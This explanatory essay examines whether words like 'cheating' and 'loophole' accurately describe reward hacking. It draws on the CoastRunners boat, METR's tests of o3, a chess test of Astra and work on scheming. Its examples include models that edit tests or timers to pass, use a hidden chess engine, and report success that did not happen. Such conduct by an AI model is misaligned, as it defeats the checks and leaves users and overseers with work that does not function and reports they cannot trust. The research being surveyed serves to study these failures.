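# Do anthropomorphic descriptions of reward hacking help or mislead the public and policymakers?

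## What reward hacking is and the human words used for it

Reward hacking, which researchers also call specification gaming, is a failure in which an AI system gets a high score in training or in a test in a way its designers did not intend. It occurs in game-playing programs, simulated robots and the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. People who report it mostly describe it as human conduct, saying that the system cheated, found a loophole, fooled its examiner or went rogue. Whether such words give the public and policymakers an accurate picture depends first on what happens when a system hacks its reward.

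Most cases of reward hacking arise from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a program (the model, or the agent when it acts over many steps) makes many attempts at a task. A grader, which may be another program, a second model or a person, gives each attempt a numerical score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's internal settings, its parameters, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Designers cannot directly measure whether a conversation is helpful or a program works, so they score something close to it that they can count, called a proxy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives everyday examples: user ratings are a proxy for helpfulness, and passed unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) are a proxy for code that works.

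A much-retold example of reward hacking is an agent that the AI company OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress along the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent steered into an isolated lagoon and circled there, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but its score was on average 20% higher than that of human players.

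Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute reward hacking to how people specify the task, not to a fault in the learning algorithm. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

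### How a hack can spread without a wish

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model acts, the training procedure scores the record of its actions afterwards, and an update to the parameters makes the better-scoring actions more likely next time. The model is not given a reward the way a dog is given a biscuit. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* traces the idea that the boat circled because it wanted points to a familiar picture of training, in which a dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. The essay instead compares training to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from the ones that do and kills the others. Eventually this produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog was ever given a biscuit.

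A calculation with invented numbers shows how far this kind of selection can go. A coding agent writes programs, and a grader runs each one against a fixed set of tests. In 1% of attempts the agent special-cases the tests, writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. Those attempts receive an average reward of 0.95. The other attempts average 0.40, because the problems are hard and only 40% of those programs work.

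Suppose that each round of training multiplies the odds of the hack (special-cased attempts divided by honest ones) by e^0.55, or about 1.73. The exponent is the difference between the two rewards, 0.95 − 0.40. This rule is based on a standard training method called natural policy gradient. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, in a simple setting, the method reduces to a rule known as multiplicative weights. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives the formula, in which each action's probability grows by a factor of e raised to the step size times the action's value. With a step size of 1, the hack's factor divided by the honest one is e^0.95 / e^0.40, or e^0.55.

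The odds start at 1 to 99, so after n rounds they are e^(0.55n) / 99. The hack reaches half of all attempts when the odds equal 1, which happens at n = ln 99 / 0.55 = 8.35, during the ninth round.

| Rounds of training | Attempts that special-case the tests | Average reward | Attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.41 | 40% |
| 4 | 8% | 0.45 | 37% |
| 8 | 45% | 0.65 | 22% |
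| 9 | 59% | 0.72 | 16% |
| 12 | 88% | 0.88 | 5% |

This process can be described without saying that the agent wants anything. A developer who watched only the average reward would see it more than double while the agent almost stopped solving problems.

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and dated the onset of hacking to the first step at which at least half of the sampled attempts hacked. The starting rate of hacking did not determine the onset, since some models that hacked more at the start reached it later, and repeated runs of the same recipe reached it at different times. The order of the problems, the step size and the number of attempts per problem also affected the timing. This may be partly because training can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced it. A hack that occurs in 1% of attempts has about a 15%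 chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts at a problem, and about a 47% chance in 64.

A neural network uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update made for one problem shifts the answers to others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a small network on single-digit multiplication with a grader that accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each of 64 problems. Both answers earned the same reward, so the simple rule predicts no change in the ratio between them. When each problem had its own accepted wrong answer, wrong answers' share of rewarded answers fell from about 13% to 2.5%, because training on the other problems kept penalising them. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, this suppression disappeared, and with a larger step size the wrong share rose by 60 percentage points on average. The table above therefore illustrates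 the mechanism but predicts the outcome of any particular run poorly.

A commercial example became public in April 2026, after OpenAI's chatbot had begun to mention goblins and gremlins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem that did not. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit also spread during training to answers given without the personality. This explanation does not require assuming that the chatbot wanted to talk about goblins.

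Still, selection leaves open what kind of system training produces. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists rival predictions: that powerful AIs will pursue reward for its own sake, that they will acquire a set of context-dependent habits, or that they may end up with almost any long-term goal. Each prediction assumes that a system with that motivation would behave in ways that training favours. The arithmetic shows that a hack can spread without the model wishing for anything, but this doesn't prove that a given model has no wishes.

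### What researchers mean by the term

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential paper, used "reward hacking" for a flaw in the objective. The designer writes down a goal that has an easy solution, which meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. In one example, an imaginary cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

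Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. It compares two reward functions, the proxy and the true one that expresses what the designers want. The proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true one. This definition doesn't require the agent to trick anyone. If the comparison covers every policy, including those that choose actions partly at random, the proxy is unhackable only when one of the two functions gives the same score whatever the agent does. Almost any useful proxy is therefore hackable in this sense, even before an agent is trained on it.

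More recent usage has shifted towards describing a model's conduct. The essay *Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two phenomena that share the name. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that scores well but that the developers would have preferred not to reward. Examples are the boat and a chatbot that learns to flatter because the model grading it scored flattery highly. In task gaming, a model takes a shortcut on a task set in words, for instance by overwriting the tests it was meant to pass. The two often occur together, but flattery does not involve a shortcut on a stated task, and training a model on documents about reward hacking can induce task gaming without a faulty reward.

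METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses "reward hacking" in the broad sense. In a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR acknowledges that the models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. It treats the behaviour as evidence of something the models learned in training, which is plausible, though the essay on terminology gives reasons to consider other origins. The origin matters in practice because repairing the grader removes a reward for hacking but may do little about a habit that came from somewhere else.

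The range of behaviors called reward hacking also makes it hard to count. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns against combining exploitation of learned rewards, visible tests and the computing environment into one rate. METR's figures support this warning. OpenAI's model o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where it could see the entire scoring function. Rogero's survey groups the circling boat under the same heading as the cyberattacks that OpenAI models carried out in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. Someone who reads "reward hacking" in a headline therefore learns little about which of these happened.

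### Three kinds of wording, and how to judge them

Anthropomorphic framing describes a non-human thing in words for human traits, states or acts. The most relevant form here is intentional wording, which attributes knowledge, aims or wishes, as in this sentence about the coding agent: "The agent cheated because it wanted a perfect score." Mechanistic wording describes only training, reward and selection: "Special-cased programs scored higher than genuine solutions, so training made special-casing more common." Institutional wording is about the people or company that chose the goal, the grader and the safeguards: "The company rewarded passed tests and did not check whether the programs worked." All three sentences could be true of the same event, but they draw the reader's attention to different things.

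In practice, writers mix language about what the agent did with language about what its developers did. In its account of the boat race, OpenAI describes an agent led to "subvert its environment" and goals that agents might misinterpret, but also says that "we assumed" the score would track the race. In its goblin report, OpenAI focuses more consistently on its own role when explaining the cause: "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures."

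The technical terms also carry human associations. "Hacking" and "gaming" describe things people do, usually on purpose and usually against someone, and "reward" suggests a treat for good behavior. Amodei and colleagues wrote that "from the agent's point of view, this is not a bug", and Krakovna and colleagues compared specification gaming to a student copying another's homework. METR points out that the boat agent could not have known that it was reward hacking. Whether current language models know when they break rules has to be tested by experiment.

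Writers can use a human word for a model's behavior and define it without reference to the model's mind. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a test should measure and how the evaluators built it, in a way that makes the result invalid. A background page that NIST, the US standards agency, published alongside adds that the definition depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. Specialists can work with this clear definition, but a newspaper reader who sees "cheating" without it will probably assume the ordinary meaning.

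So the useful question about a wording is what a reader can do with it, and four tests cover most of what the public and policymakers need:

- Does the reader explain the failure correctly? For the coding agent, that means seeing that the grader gave high scores to programs that solved nothing. A reader who pictures a broken machine has missed it, and so has one who pictures a grudge.
- Does the reader predict new cases? Someone who has understood the example should expect more special-casing where the tests are fixed and honest success is rare, and should not expect the agent to start stealing passwords merely because "it cheats".
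- Does the reader choose a fitting remedy? Fresh tests that the agent has not seen would address the fault in the example. A reprimand would not, at least on the facts given.
- Does the reader place responsibility where it belongs, with whoever chose the tests, watched the score climb and released the product?

A wording can do well on one of these and badly on another. A reader who hears that the agent cheated may rightly expect it to exploit the next set of visible tests, but may also conclude that the agent is the one to blame. No known experiment has compared what readers understand when they are told the agent "cheated" with what other readers understand from a plainer account of reward hacking. The evidence therefore has to come from related research, beginning with what the human words mean.

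## What "cheating" and "finding a loophole" claim about a machine

Someone who says "the agent cheated" reports an event and also attributes some kind of mind to the agent. Philosophers disagree about when a machine should be described this way. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential and permissive answer is that talk of a machine's beliefs and desires is justified when it predicts the machine's behaviour better than simpler descriptions do.

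### Predicting a machine by treating it as rational

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, described three ways to predict what a chess-playing computer will do. In the design stance, someone who knows the program works through its instructions, assuming that the machine runs as designed. In the physical stance, someone applies the laws of physics to the machine's components, which is hopeless for a whole game but works well for predicting what an unplugged computer will do. The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for either method. An opponent did better with the intentional stance, which treats the computer as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The opponent asked which move would be most rational, given the goal of checkmate, the rules, and the information the computer had.

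Dennett treated the choice between stances as practical. The same person could take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it. He thought it made no difference whether one spoke of the computer's "beliefs" or "belief-analogues", because the predictions were the same. Ten years later he went further in *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981), arguing that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He applied the stance to thermostats, clams, apple trees and even lightning, which an electrician had told him sometimes "gets tricked" into taking a second-best path to the ground.

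If lightning can be tricked, the standard looks too loose to settle whether a coding agent can cheat. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a stricter standard, that an intentional explanation must unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. A thermostat fails this test because one simple mechanism explains everything that its supposed wish for warmth would. An animal passes if it seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* makes a similar point about a hammer, which one can treat as an agent without gaining any information about what it will do.

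Only some cases of reward hacking meet Bennett's condition. The three reappearing targets and the points they gave explain everything OpenAI reported about the boat that circled in the lagoon, so "it wanted points" adds little. But a coding agent might edit the tests in one task, copy a stored answer in another and special-case the inputs in a third. A file-by-file account would list three unrelated edits. Saying "it tries to get a passing mark any way it can" groups them and suggests what to expect in a fourth task.

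Choosing the right goal to attribute is difficult. Dennett's method was to start with the desires a system ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. A boat-racing agent ought to want to win the race, but predicting its behaviour from that goal would fail. An observer who switches to "it wants points" after watching the boat circle has explained the behaviour but hasn't yet predicted anything. Dennett's discussion of creatures on an unknown planet gives a better starting point. He argued that if natural selection shaped them, an observer can expect behaviour that favours their survival. Training selects for score, so an observer can likewise expect behaviour that scores, whatever the designers had in mind. Even this expectation could turn out wrong. If someone moved the targets and the boat kept circling the empty lagoon, "it repeats what scored in training" would predict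 its behaviour better.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts Dennett's practical test but warns that it is harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. What a model appears to believe changes easily with context, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If an agent seems to know a rule in one transcript, that is therefore weaker evidence about its next task than it would be for a person.

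### The case for plainer words

The computer scientist Drew McDermott worried more about researchers fooling themselves than about prediction. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL", which he called wishful mnemonics. A researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show, and "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself". McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something. He did not object to naming code by its purpose in ordinary programming, and a passage quoted in *danger of suggestive terminology* calls that practice "liberating and enlightening". Such names are probably less misleading because anyone can check whether a routine named SORT sorts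 its input.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) extends the complaint to the names of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare systems. When a program beats people on a benchmark named after reading, the result is the headline "Computers are getting better than humans at reading", though the program may lack most of the abilities that "reading" covers.

McDermott's exercise also works on reports of reward hacking. A writer can replace "cheated" with "G0034" and list the instruction the agent received, the files it opened, the edits it made and what it reported afterwards. The evidence supports "cheated" only if a reader would conclude from that list alone that the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

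Murray Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, was more tolerant of everyday usage. People say that a phone thinks it is in the car park, and in *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considered such talk harmless because nobody then tells a mail server to try harder. This reason is weaker for language models, because telling one to "think step by step" can improve its answers. Shanahan compared Bob, who answers a question about the geography of Rwanda, with BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model. Bob can check his answer by looking, asking, or consulting a book, whereas the model inside BOT only estimates which words are likely to come next. Shanahan thought it was a category mistake to ascribe beliefs to the bare model. He thought ascribing them to the whole system at least made sense, but was still wrong in BOT's case.

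Readers took this as a claim that language models can never believe anything, but Shanahan (2024) rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*. His point was about how well the word "belief" fits. It belongs originally to creatures that find things out and change what they do as a result, and a simple chatbot cannot walk across a room to see whether a pot is full of water. The need for caution lessens as a system becomes able to take in images, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot. A coding agent that runs a test, reads the error message and changes its next edit is doing something quite like looking in the pot. On Shanahan's scale, then, "the agent expected the test to fail" needs fewer caveats than a similar statement about BOT, though to say "the agent cheated" is to claim a good deal more.

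Others want the human words replaced. An article by Nanna Inie, Zukerman and the linguist Emily Bender, published in *First Monday* in February 2026, sorts anthropomorphic descriptions of AI into eight categories, including cognition, emotion, communication and human roles. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing AI"*, summarises their proposed substitutes: "artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation", a model "reflects" bias instead of showing it, and "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". The general rule is to make people the agents of the sentence or to choose a verb that implies less agency. The *First Monday* article also lists four risks of human-like wording: misplaced trust, the assumption that skill at one task carries over to others, confusion about who is accountable, and greater harm to some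 groups than to others.

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, object even to words for failures, such as "ignore", because only something capable of paying attention can ignore anything. By the same reasoning, only something capable of playing fair can cheat. They also object that making the system the subject of the sentence hides the people who build and use it. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, make the same complaint in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone* about headlines such as "AI Models that Lie, Cheat and Plot Murder". They recommend describing effects, such as writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" instead of that it changed its mind.

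The argument about accountability is the strongest part of this case because it doesn't depend on any theory of mind. Whatever goes on inside a coding agent, "the agent cheated" leaves out who gave it access to the tests. The argument about accuracy is weaker. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji state that generative AI "does not (and cannot) feel, understand, or intend anything", but knowing this would require a settled account of intention. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that no theory of belief, desire and intention is universally accepted. There was also little evidence that the words themselves do harm when the campaign to replace them began. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), an earlier paper by Inie and colleagues, acknowledged that few scientific studies had examined the specific effects of anthropomorphic language.

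Stephen Downes, a Canadian blogger, doubts that the words fool anyone. Downes (2026) observes that people talk this way about pets, appliances and the weather, and may just be using familiar, easy vocabulary. Shanahan's mail server example suggests that such shorthand is harmless as long as nobody acts on it literally. According to *AI and World Models* (2026), people do take it literally with language models, because inferring a mind in anything that converses is a human instinct. Dennett's chess player adopts the intentional stance for a game and can drop it afterwards, a choice that isn't open to a newspaper reader who has never heard of another stance.

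Human terms may also affect what specialists look for. In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2026) used a language model to check whether "he" or "she" would fit the systems described in research abstracts better than "it", sentence by sentence. Between 2007 and 2022, the share of computational linguistics abstracts with at least one such sentence rose from 5% to 11%. Their main concern is the assumptions behind the words. In a 2025 preprint, they give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. Someone who thinks of it as a character flaw may try prompts about independence and self-assertion. They suggest treating deceptive output as role-play, which directs attention to the training data and the effects of reinforcement learning.

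A developer who thinks of reward hacking as cheating could likewise write sterner instructions and leave a faulty grader in place. But the comparison can also help. Exam boards keep their questions secret, and hidden tests are a sensible remedy for an agent that special-cases visible ones. Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to use both ways of thinking. Their examples show that approaches without a human model can work well, but they don't show that human vocabulary stopped anyone from finding those approaches.

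### Knowledge without malice

Defenders of the human words can reply by appealing to functionalism, a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that identifies a mental state by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it produces. On this view, a state that plays the role of knowledge counts as knowledge, whether it is in a brain or in the parameters of a network. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* describes a related position, interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them explains its behaviour well. For example, cell biology could explain why a person bought a cup of coffee, but the explanation would be vastly more complex than "she wanted coffee and believed that buying it was the best way to get it", and not enough better at predicting what she would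 have done in other circumstances to justify the added complexity.

If a coding agent knows it has been told not to change the tests, that knowledge should affect its behavior in fairly specific ways. It should change the tests less often than it would without the instruction. If it changes them anyway, it might do so mostly where nobody checks, and leave the change out of its report. It should also state the rule correctly when asked. It would be hard to predict an agent that behaved in all these ways without saying that it knew the rule, and a functionalist would say that this is all "knew" has to mean. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models behave like this and whether they represent such rules internally.

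Malice requires more, because it involves wanting to harm someone. If an agent knows a rule and has a strong tendency to get tests passed, that is enough to explain why it edits the tests, and any harm to the customer is a side effect. A functionalist could accept that a machine was malicious if it had a state that played the same role as malice. Editing tests to raise its score is not evidence of such a state, but damaging a customer's files even when this lowered its score would be some evidence.

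Guilt, in the sense of deserving blame, is a separate question that depends on whether the agent can recognise a reason not to act and answer to others for ignoring it. Dennett said that treating a chess computer as rational was independent of its "position or lack of position in the community of moral agents". Someone can therefore hold only the developers responsible while using the intentional stance to predict that an agent will exploit a weak test. In ordinary English, "cheated" makes it hard to separate behaviour from blame, because the word is used both to describe what someone did and to reproach them for it.

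### Breaking a rule or keeping to its letter

Cheating ordinarily means deliberately breaking a rule that one knows is in force, usually to gain an advantage. A loophole is a gap between what a rule was meant to prevent and what its wording prevents, so a person who uses one still obeys the rule as written. In taxation, for example, someone who moves income into an exempt type of trust is using a loophole, while someone who hides the income is cheating. A legislature can close the loophole by amending the law, but hiding the income is already illegal, so the authorities need audits and penalties to deal with it.

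By this standard the boat didn't cheat, because no rule of the game or instruction from OpenAI prohibited circling. The robot arm that flipped the red block didn't cheat either. "Loophole" comes closer, since in both cases the scoring rewarded something the designers had meant to exclude. But "finding" a loophole suggests that the agent looked for a gap and recognised one, whereas training can reinforce a hack that the agent hit on by chance. "Loophole" also implies that the agent was following the exact wording of a rule, but a reward doesn't permit or forbid anything.

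Language models receive instructions in words, so they have rules they can break. If a user tells an agent not to edit the tests and it edits them anyway, it has broken the user's rule. It also gets full marks if the grader only counts passed tests. "Cheating" then refers to breaking the user's rule, and "loophole" to the weakness in the grader.

Breaches of unstated rules are harder to classify. A human programmer hired to make a program pass its tests understands that the tests should not be changed. If the programmer rewrites them, the client will rightly feel cheated, even if the contract didn't mention the tests. Whether the same judgement fits an agent depends on whether it has learned this convention. An instruction that omits the convention doesn't show whether the agent has learned it. Hamin and Edelman define cheating by the evaluator's intent, so their definition covers even behaviour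 that followed every stated rule.

The distinction matters most for choosing a remedy. If the instruction had a gap, the developer can fill it. If the gap was in the grader, the developer can score something closer to the real goal. If the agent disregarded a clear instruction, another one may not help much. The developer then has reason to restrict what the agent can change, have someone review its edits, and find out what in its training led it to disregard the instruction.

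### One event in four wordings

Suppose a shop's program calculates delivery charges by weight. One of its twelve tests checks that the charge for a 3 kg parcel is £9, but the program returns £6. The shop tells a coding agent to make the program pass its tests and doesn't say to leave the tests alone. The agent opens the test file, changes the expected figure to £6 and reports that all twelve tests pass. The report is true, but the shop still undercharges for heavy parcels.

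A journalist could describe this event in at least four ways:

- **Cheating:** "The agent cheated by rewriting a test it was supposed to pass."
- **Loophole:** "The agent found a loophole: nobody had told it not to change the tests."
- **Mechanistic:** "Training had rewarded passed tests, and the agent's output overwrote the test file instead of correcting the program."
- **Institutional:** "The company sold a coding agent that could rewrite the tests its customers used to check its work."

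The table lists what a reader could reasonably infer from each sentence alone. The entries are based on the ordinary meanings of the words, not on measurements of how readers respond.

| Wording | Did the agent know? | Who is at fault? | Will it recur elsewhere? | What is the remedy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating | Yes, it knew the tests were off limits | The agent | Yes, perhaps in tasks that have nothing to do with tests | Supervision, punishment or a more honest agent |
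| Loophole | It understood the instruction well enough to see the gap | Whoever wrote the instruction | Yes, wherever instructions leave gaps | Tell the agent not to change tests |
| Mechanistic | Probably not | Nobody in particular | Probably not, once someone corrects the error | Adjust the reward or lock the file |
| Institutional | No indication | The company | In products that the company builds the same way | Better safeguards and checks before release |

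On the facts given, "cheating" implies too much about what the agent knew. If the shop had written "do not change the tests", "loophole" would be false, because the agent would have broken an explicit rule. If the agent had also reported that it had corrected the calculation, there would be a stronger case that it knew what it was doing, though other explanations would still be possible.

The two wordings differ more in whom they blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* warns that human-like framing can present an output as the system's own "judgement" and so dilute accountability. "Cheating" has this effect here. "Loophole" moves the blame to the customer, who wrote the instruction. That seems unfair, since the customer asked for something any programmer would have understood, and the company had decided what the agent could edit.

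The mechanistic sentence avoids unsupported claims about the agent's mind, but it can also mislead. A reader who knows ordinary software will probably picture a bug, a mistake in one place that stays fixed once repaired. If the company locks the test file, the agent can no longer make this edit, but it might instead write a program that returns £9 for a parcel of exactly 3 kg and still undercharges for one of 4 kg. The two hacks have almost nothing in common as changes to files, which is why Bennett's condition favours a broader description. Training on one kind of task can also change behaviour on others, as OpenAI found with its goblins. The word "cheating" has its faults, but it prepares the reader for the possibility that the agent will try again in a different way.

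Mechanistic wording can also go beyond what anyone has established, because the tendency to edit tests may not have come from the reward. The phrase "training had rewarded" also leaves out the people who chose the reward, just as "the agent cheated" does.

The institutional sentence includes the company's role, but it doesn't explain why the agent edited the test, and a careless reader might think the company intended the edit. A writer with room for a few sentences can avoid most of these problems: "The agent changed the test instead of fixing the program. The customer had not forbidden this, and the company had given the agent access to the test file. In other tasks the agent has used different shortcuts to get passing marks, so locking the file may not be enough." A writer should include the last sentence only with evidence from those other tasks.

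## What experiments on AI models show about whether they know they are breaking rules

Whether the word "cheated" misleads readers depends partly on whether it is accurate, and it was not accurate for the game-playing agents of the 2010s. As METR notes, the agent that drove the circling boat had no general knowledge of what the objects in its game represented, so it could not represent what its designers wanted. Language models can describe which behaviours their developers object to and why. They can also claim that they would never do such things, and then do them. Experimenters can therefore look for evidence that a model represents a rule and that the rule affects its behaviour.

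### What o3 answered when asked

METR's June 2025 study focused on OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a very fast program, and a scorer would time it and compare its output with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already calculated and interfered with the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On another task, from a set of AI research problems, o3 eventually hacked in every run.

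Other cases were less clear. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hack was what the user wanted. In many runs of a programming-contest task, it tried to read answers that did not exist. METR counted this as reward hacking because it looked like a habit left over from training, but conceded that it might not be cheating. METR left one task out of its figures because it could not tell whether models were disregarding the instructions or had forgotten them.

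If o3 hacked because it misunderstood what people wanted, a clearer instruction should have helped. METR added one of four instructions to a task about speeding up a training script. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to hack. Rogero reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
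| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70% |

With 20 runs per wording, the differences between the rows could be due to chance. But no instruction came close to stopping the behaviour, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for it. People who attempted METR's tasks also seem to have understood the unwritten rule. They earned more for higher scores, yet METR knew of only one who had hacked in the way the models did. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

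Two explanations of o3's "no" are still possible. The model may have represented the user's intention while it planned the hack and gone ahead regardless. Or it may be able to judge a plan when asked, but have made this one without using that judgement. METR asked its question after o3 had made the plan, so the answer is consistent with both explanations.

The chain of thought, the working notes that reasoning models write before they answer, provides a little evidence about whether models know they are breaking rules. OpenAI ran a classifier built by METR on 2,752 of METR's earlier queries to o3, and METR confirmed that the flagged notes contained reasoning about hacking. Rogero quotes notes from OpenAI models in training that include the words "Let's hack". This suggests that the idea of a hack sometimes came before the hack itself. But programmers also call any quick fix a hack, and the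 *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) points towards a more innocent reading. According to Rogero, 72% of the hacking episodes in that benchmark came with an explicit rationale, which suggested to Thaman that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

Instructions had more effect in a larger study, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, July 2026), which gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. Adding explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. A functionalist would look for this kind of difference. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and cheating increased in four models. The study's 1,518 runs amount to one per combination of model, task and instructions, so these increases may be noise.

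### An unclear instruction in a chess test

Sometimes the instructions are at fault. In November 2026, Hoang repeated an earlier chess test on a version of OpenAI's model Astra (*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, 2026). The prompt described the test as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and of the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Only a win scored. The model could access a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, and the prompt neither offered nor prohibited it. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned it in its final output.

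This looks like cheating with a hidden computer. Hoang doubted that Astra was cheating, because OpenAI had trained it to use tools, and a model might reasonably count its tools as part of its ability. Hoang therefore linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short note defining it as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The note did not prohibit using the engine. In all five runs, Astra read the note first, did not use the engine, and lost.

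Hoang then tried 41 variations and tested the five most promising in ten fresh games each. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to 1 game in 10. Three one-line definitions that mentioned reasoning reduced it to none, but one that mentioned only "your own knowledge" left it at 3 in 10. The samples are small. A model that used the engine 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of avoiding it in five games in a row, though even 45% is far below 20 out of 20.

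"Misread the task" fits these results better than "cheated". Astra did something the testers had not intended, and Hoang accepts that the original wording reasonably implied that the engine was off limits, as most people entering a test of their chess ability would know. But the 20 games provide no evidence that Astra understood the engine to be forbidden and used it anyway. The later games suggest that it did not, because it stopped using the engine once the wording ruled it out, even though the engine was its only realistic way of winning. Astra's silence about the engine proves little, since the prompt did not ask how it had chosen its moves.

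Brendan Long, commenting on Hoang's post, objected that a tester can keep trying phrasings until one works, but someone who uses an AI for practical work needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. That is a good reason to worry about Astra's behaviour, whether or not Astra knew of any rule.

The chess test also suggests that evaluators could state the rule plainly and repeat the test before they use the word. Astra stopped the behavior once the rule was stated, but o3 continued in METR's experiment.

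### The warning from ape-language research

A year earlier, twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had complained in *Lessons from a Chimp* that studies of AI often describe models in human terms that the evidence doesn't support (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

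Attempts to teach apes sign language seemed successful at first. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". A gorilla called Koko learned more than 1,000. The psychologist Herbert Terrace initially hoped that his own chimpanzee, Nim, would one day interpret for its relatives in the African jungle. But when he recorded every session and analysed the signs statistically, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. The trainer of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, had similarly cued it with his breathing. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was mostly a repeated demand for an orange. Terrace's simpler explanation was that the animals signed more or less at random until they got what they wanted. Summerfield and colleagues liken this behaviour to reward hacking.

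They find similar faults in the research on scheming: a reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerated interpretation. A well-known anecdote has GPT-4 deceiving a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep bots out. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In an earlier chess study, the definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A bad move would look the same. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main claim about o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games.)

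One paper concluded that models often know when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary conversations. Summerfield and colleagues compare this use of "know" to saying that a program trained to sort indoor from outdoor photographs knows whether its own computer is indoors.

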